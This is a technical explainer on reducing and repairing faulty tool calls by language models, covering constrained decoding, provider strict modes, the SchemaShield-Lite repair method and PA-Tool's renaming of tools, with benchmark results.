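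## Catching and repairing bad calls without retraining

A developer who uses a model through a provider usually can't retrain it, but can control what it reads and what happens to its output. Restricting the output prevents calls that break the schema, validation finds such calls afterward, and clearer names make mistakes less likely but don't detect them.

### Restricted output, token by token

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few letters. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Restricted output, also known as constrained decoding, rules out some of these tokens. In the general method that *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes, the software checks whether each token would be a valid continuation of the text so far. If *p*ⱼ is the probability of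 token *j*, and *m*ⱼ is 1 for a valid token and 0 for an invalid one, the new probability is

*p*′ⱼ = *m*ⱼ*p*ⱼ / Σᵢ *m*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

The set of valid tokens changes as the output grows. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of an object with a single field, `value`. An opening brace is valid at the start but not after the model has written `{"val`. OpenAI converts each schema into a grammar in advance so its software can quickly look up the valid tokens at every step.

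Suppose the candidate tools are `get_air_quality` and the misspelled `get_waether`, and that after writing `get_w`, the model gives `eather` a probability of 90% and `aether` 8%. Only `aether` leads to a listed name, so restricting output to listed names raises its probability to 100%, and the model writes `get_waether`. This restriction would therefore have prevented the silent spelling corrections in RoTBench.

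Software that restricts a model to listed tool names checks only whether the text so far could still become one of those names. If the forecast tool has the random name `xq7_vkd`, a model that would otherwise write `get_weather` may begin with `get_`. The software allows this because of `get_air_quality`, the only listed name that starts that way. The model must then finish that name, and the program returns pollution figures without reporting an error. Without the restriction, the model would have written a nonexistent name and the program would have reported an error.

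### What strict modes guarantee

According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, setting `strict: true` guarantees that a call uses a valid tool name and that its arguments follow the tool's schema. If a booking tool requires a whole number of passengers, the model can write 2 but not "two". OpenAI recommends always using its strict mode, which requires the schema to forbid extra fields and mark every field as required, so a field meant to be optional must instead accept an empty value. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* describes several modes, only some of which ensure that calls follow the schema.

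| Provider and setting | What the setting ensures | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, `strict: true` | Valid tool name, arguments that follow the schema | When the developer sets it for a tool |
| OpenAI, `strict: true` | Calls that follow the schema | By default in the newer Responses interface if the schema can be converted, but not in Chat Completions |
| Google, VALIDATED | Either ordinary text or a call that follows the schema | By default only when the request also uses built-in tools or structured output |
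| Google, ANY | Always a call, and one that follows the schema | When the developer selects it |

A developer has to check that the guarantee applies. If a request to OpenAI's Responses API doesn't specify strict mode and the schema is incompatible with it, the system falls back to best effort and marks the tool `strict: false`.

Strong models can need the restriction too. In *Better Models* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher describes how Claude Opus 4.8 added invented fields, such as `requireUnique`, to calls to a file-editing tool. The program rejected these calls even though the text to be edited was correct. This happened about 20% of the time in one user's session, and strict mode eliminated it in Ronacher's runs. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same problem, but older Claude models did not. Ronacher suspects that the newer models had learned the schema of Anthropic's own editing tool so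 thoroughly that they followed a different schema less reliably. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, the error resembles the correction of `get_waether` to a more familiar name.

### Valid calls that are still wrong

None of these guarantees covers the choice of tool. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Restricting the model's output fixed invented function names and a field written as `PerPage` instead of `perPage`, but it could not fix calls where the model chose the wrong option from several valid ones or entered a permitted but incorrect value.

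*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how restricting a model's output affects both the validity and the accuracy of its calls on the same benchmark. The Llama and Mistral models already wrote valid calls every time, and the restriction did not change their accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points and accuracy by 5.5. If the restriction affected only calls that would otherwise have been invalid, about a third of the calls it made valid were also correct.

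Restricted output can also make a model more likely to call a tool when none is suitable. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three small Qwen3 models 200 questions from MetaTool twice, once with a suitable tool in the list and once without. The permitted answers always included "None". When the smallest model had to answer in English on one line, restricting its output raised its correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0% but lowered its correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%.

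Restricted output clearly reduced correct refusals compared with completely free output in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and clearly increased them in none. It turned 698 individual outputs into correct refusals, but 545 of those had contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that the restriction repairs the output without improving the model's judgment. But the effect varies between models. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, restricted output lowered correct refusals from 83.6% to 60.9% for Qwen2.5-3B but raised them from 43.6% to 72.3% for Llama-3.2-3B.

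### SchemaShield-Lite: validate, then repair once

Instead of preventing invalid calls, a program can look for them and ask the model to try again. Chattopadhyay and colleagues developed SchemaShield-Lite (October 2026) for this purpose. It works in four steps:

1. The software writes a compact card for each tool, with its name, description, required fields and types.
2. After the model makes a call, a validator checks the tool name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments. It leaves a valid call alone.
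3. If the call has no tool name, the model chooses again from the visible tools.
4. The model gets one chance to repair the call. The prompt contains the task, the card, the failed call and a list of its errors. Where the provider allows it, the software also forces the model to use the tool it has already named.

The main test used Qwen3.5-9B with altered descriptions, renamed parameters and added distractors. The table gives the results on 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH and 200 from the Berkeley leaderboard.

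| Result | DICE-BENCH | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with altered schemas (%) | 71.7 | 58.0 |
| Accuracy after repair (%) | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| Tasks that went from wrong to right | 29 | 45 |
| Of these, tasks the model had solved with the original schemas | 19 | 33 |
| Of these, tasks it had already failed | 10 | 12 |
| Additional tokens (%) | 32.6 | 47.1 |

The repair did not turn any correct call into a wrong one. But about a third of the DICE-BENCH gains and a quarter of the Berkeley gains fixed errors that the altered schemas had not caused. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not apply the repair to calls made with the original schemas, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy drop would remain if both sets of calls were repaired.

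A second attempt alone improved accuracy much less than SchemaShield-Lite did. In separate runs, repeating the same prompt raised accuracy from 71.3% to 72.7% on DICE-BENCH and from 59.0% to 61.0% on the Berkeley tasks. Telling the model that its call was invalid and listing the tool names raised accuracy to 75.3% and 62.5%, while SchemaShield-Lite reached 81.3% and 79.5%.

The plain retry is a weak baseline, however, because the researchers ran the model at temperature 0, where it tends to give the same answer each time. They also allowed longer outputs in the repair step than in the first call, which may have helped because many failed calls were incomplete. They did not test restricting the output from the start, which could have prevented many of the same failures.

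The standardized cards may be useful even without the repair. In another set of runs, adding them to the first prompt raised accuracy on the altered Berkeley tasks from 64.0% to 81.0%, about the same as the full method's. The repair step in those runs received the correct tool, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not specify whether the first prompt had a card for every tool or only for the correct one, which would have given away the answer.

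The method uses extra tokens and time only when validation fails, but failures were frequent enough for this overhead to matter. It repaired 48 DICE-BENCH calls, each using about twice as many tokens as an ordinary call. On a rerun of the Berkeley tasks, repair added an average of 3.5 seconds per task to a first call of about 9 seconds.

Results on other models depended on whether the model could name a tool. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, improved from 63.5% to 84.5% on the Berkeley tasks. Llama 4 Scout rose from 63.5% to 66.5%, a gain of six tasks. The altered schemas had broken eleven tasks for Llama 4 Scout, and the repair recovered one of them. In 43 tasks, the model did not give a usable tool name even after the retry. GPT-4o mini, which had lost little to the altered schemas, rose from 84.0% to 86.0%, a gain of four tasks that could easily be due to chance (*p*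 = 0.125).

Validation also misses wrong calls that follow the schema. Of the wrong calls Qwen3.5-9B made with altered schemas, 22 of 85 on DICE-BENCH and 11 of 84 on the Berkeley tasks passed validation, so they never triggered the repair.

### PA-Tool: names that the model would have chosen

PA-Tool, which *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* introduced in October 2025, changes the schema before the model sees a request. It gives the model a tool's description and asks it to make up a name, 32 times, with some randomness. It then counts how many of the other suggestions are similar to each one:

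φ(*s*ᵢ) = number of *j* ≠ *i* with *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) ≤ 0.2 × ℓ.

Here *d* is the number of single-character edits that turn one name into the other, and ℓ is the length of the longest suggestion. If that length is 15, names up to three edits apart count as similar. PA-Tool picks the name with the highest count and breaks ties by choosing the one closest to the name the model gives without randomness. For a tool originally named `DietTool`, it selected `diet_insights`, although `diet_tracker` had come up more often.

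It renames the parameters the same way. The process takes 8 to 16 seconds for a whole benchmark, and a lookup table translates finished calls back to the original names.

The researchers compared these new names with EasyTool's rewritten descriptions. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct tool choices on RoTBench's clean cases, followed by the average for MetaTool's four kinds of task.

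| Model | Original schema | New names | Rewritten descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4 / 65.7 | 18.1 / 66.9 | 19.1 / 69.7 | 22.9 / 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 / 72.7 | 55.2 / 78.9 | 50.5 / 78.0 | 52.4 / 77.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2 / 59.1 | 62.9 / 68.6 | 56.2 / 63.6 | 66.7 / 61.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 / 66.9 | 68.6 / 76.2 | 59.0 / 71.9 | 64.8 / 71.6 |

New names helped every model on both benchmarks. They helped more than rewritten descriptions did for every model except the smallest Qwen. On RoTBench, the gains were 6 to 11 requests out of 105. On MetaTool, all four models did worse with both methods than with new names alone, although the paper describes the methods as complementary.

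The comparison may be unfair to descriptions because each small model rewrote the ones it used, in one or two sentences. Llama-3.2-3B chose correctly between similar tools 55.0% of the time with the original descriptions and 45.3% with the rewritten ones, so its rewriting may have removed details that distinguished the tools. A person or a stronger model might have written better descriptions.

### What the success of familiar names implies

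PA-Tool derives each name from a description that the model could already read, so it adds no facts to the schema. The model still chooses better once the same information is in the name, which is good evidence that small models use names more effectively than descriptions.

It is weaker evidence that a name has to match the habits of a particular model. Some of MetaTool's original names are uninformative. For example, `Figlet` converts text into lettering made of keyboard characters, and PA-Tool renamed it `ascii_converter`. Human raters preferred the new names in just over half of the comparisons and the originals in about a tenth. When two people with software experience renamed the MetaTool tools, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 74.6%, almost as high as the 76.2% with its own names. The gap was wider for Llama-3.2-3B, 61.8% compared with 68.6%, so familiarity may matter more for some models.

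Familiar names may help a model write a valid call as well as choose the right tool. When the researchers restricted the output to listed names, PA-Tool's names improved tool selection on RoTBench for only one of the four models. The other three scored one to four points lower than with the original names, a difference that could be due to chance with 105 requests.

Larger models have less to gain. On RoTBench, new names raised GPT-4.1-mini from 79.1% to 82.9%, while Llama-3.3-70B slipped from 75.2% to 74.3%.

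Renaming a tool accommodates a model's reliance on names, whereas the training methods try to reduce it. If the description is wrong, a new name based on it will repeat the mistake and remove a mismatch that could have alerted someone.

### Two bad calls

The Oslo question shows which errors each remedy catches. Suppose again that the forecast tool is called `get_waether` and shares its parameters with `get_air_quality`. One model corrects the typo and calls `get_weather`, while another calls `get_air_quality`.

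| Remedy | Call to `get_weather` | Call to `get_air_quality` |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted output | Prevented, since the model can write only listed names | Allowed |
| Nearest-name correction | Changed to `get_waether` | Left alone, because the name is on the list |
| SchemaShield-Lite | Detected as invalid, so the model can try again | Passes validation |
| PA-Tool | Unlikely, because a new name replaces the typo | Not detected, though clearer names may make it less likely |

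Nearest-name correction replaces an unlisted name with the most similar listed one. It has to compare letters to match `get_weather` with `get_waether`, which are only two edits apart. Comparing whole words would find only `get` in common, which `get_air_quality` also contains. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, two versions of this correction, one based on shared words and one on similarity of meaning, helped little. Neither improved Llama-3.1-8B's tool selection on the clean RoTBench cases.

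A retry may not fix the first call either, because the model could correct the spelling again. Restricting the output is more dependable here because the model can then produce only the exact spelling in the tool's definition.

The second call would still be a problem if the two tools had different parameters. Suppose `get_air_quality` also required a pollutant and the model left it out. SchemaShield-Lite would detect the missing field, but it would keep the tool the model had named and prompt the model only to complete the call. The model might then add "ozone", and the program would run a valid request for ozone levels in Oslo. The model could first notice the mistake when it read the result and found no forecast. That is soon enough to call the other tool for a question about rain, but if the call had issued a refund, the money might already have gone to the wrong customer.
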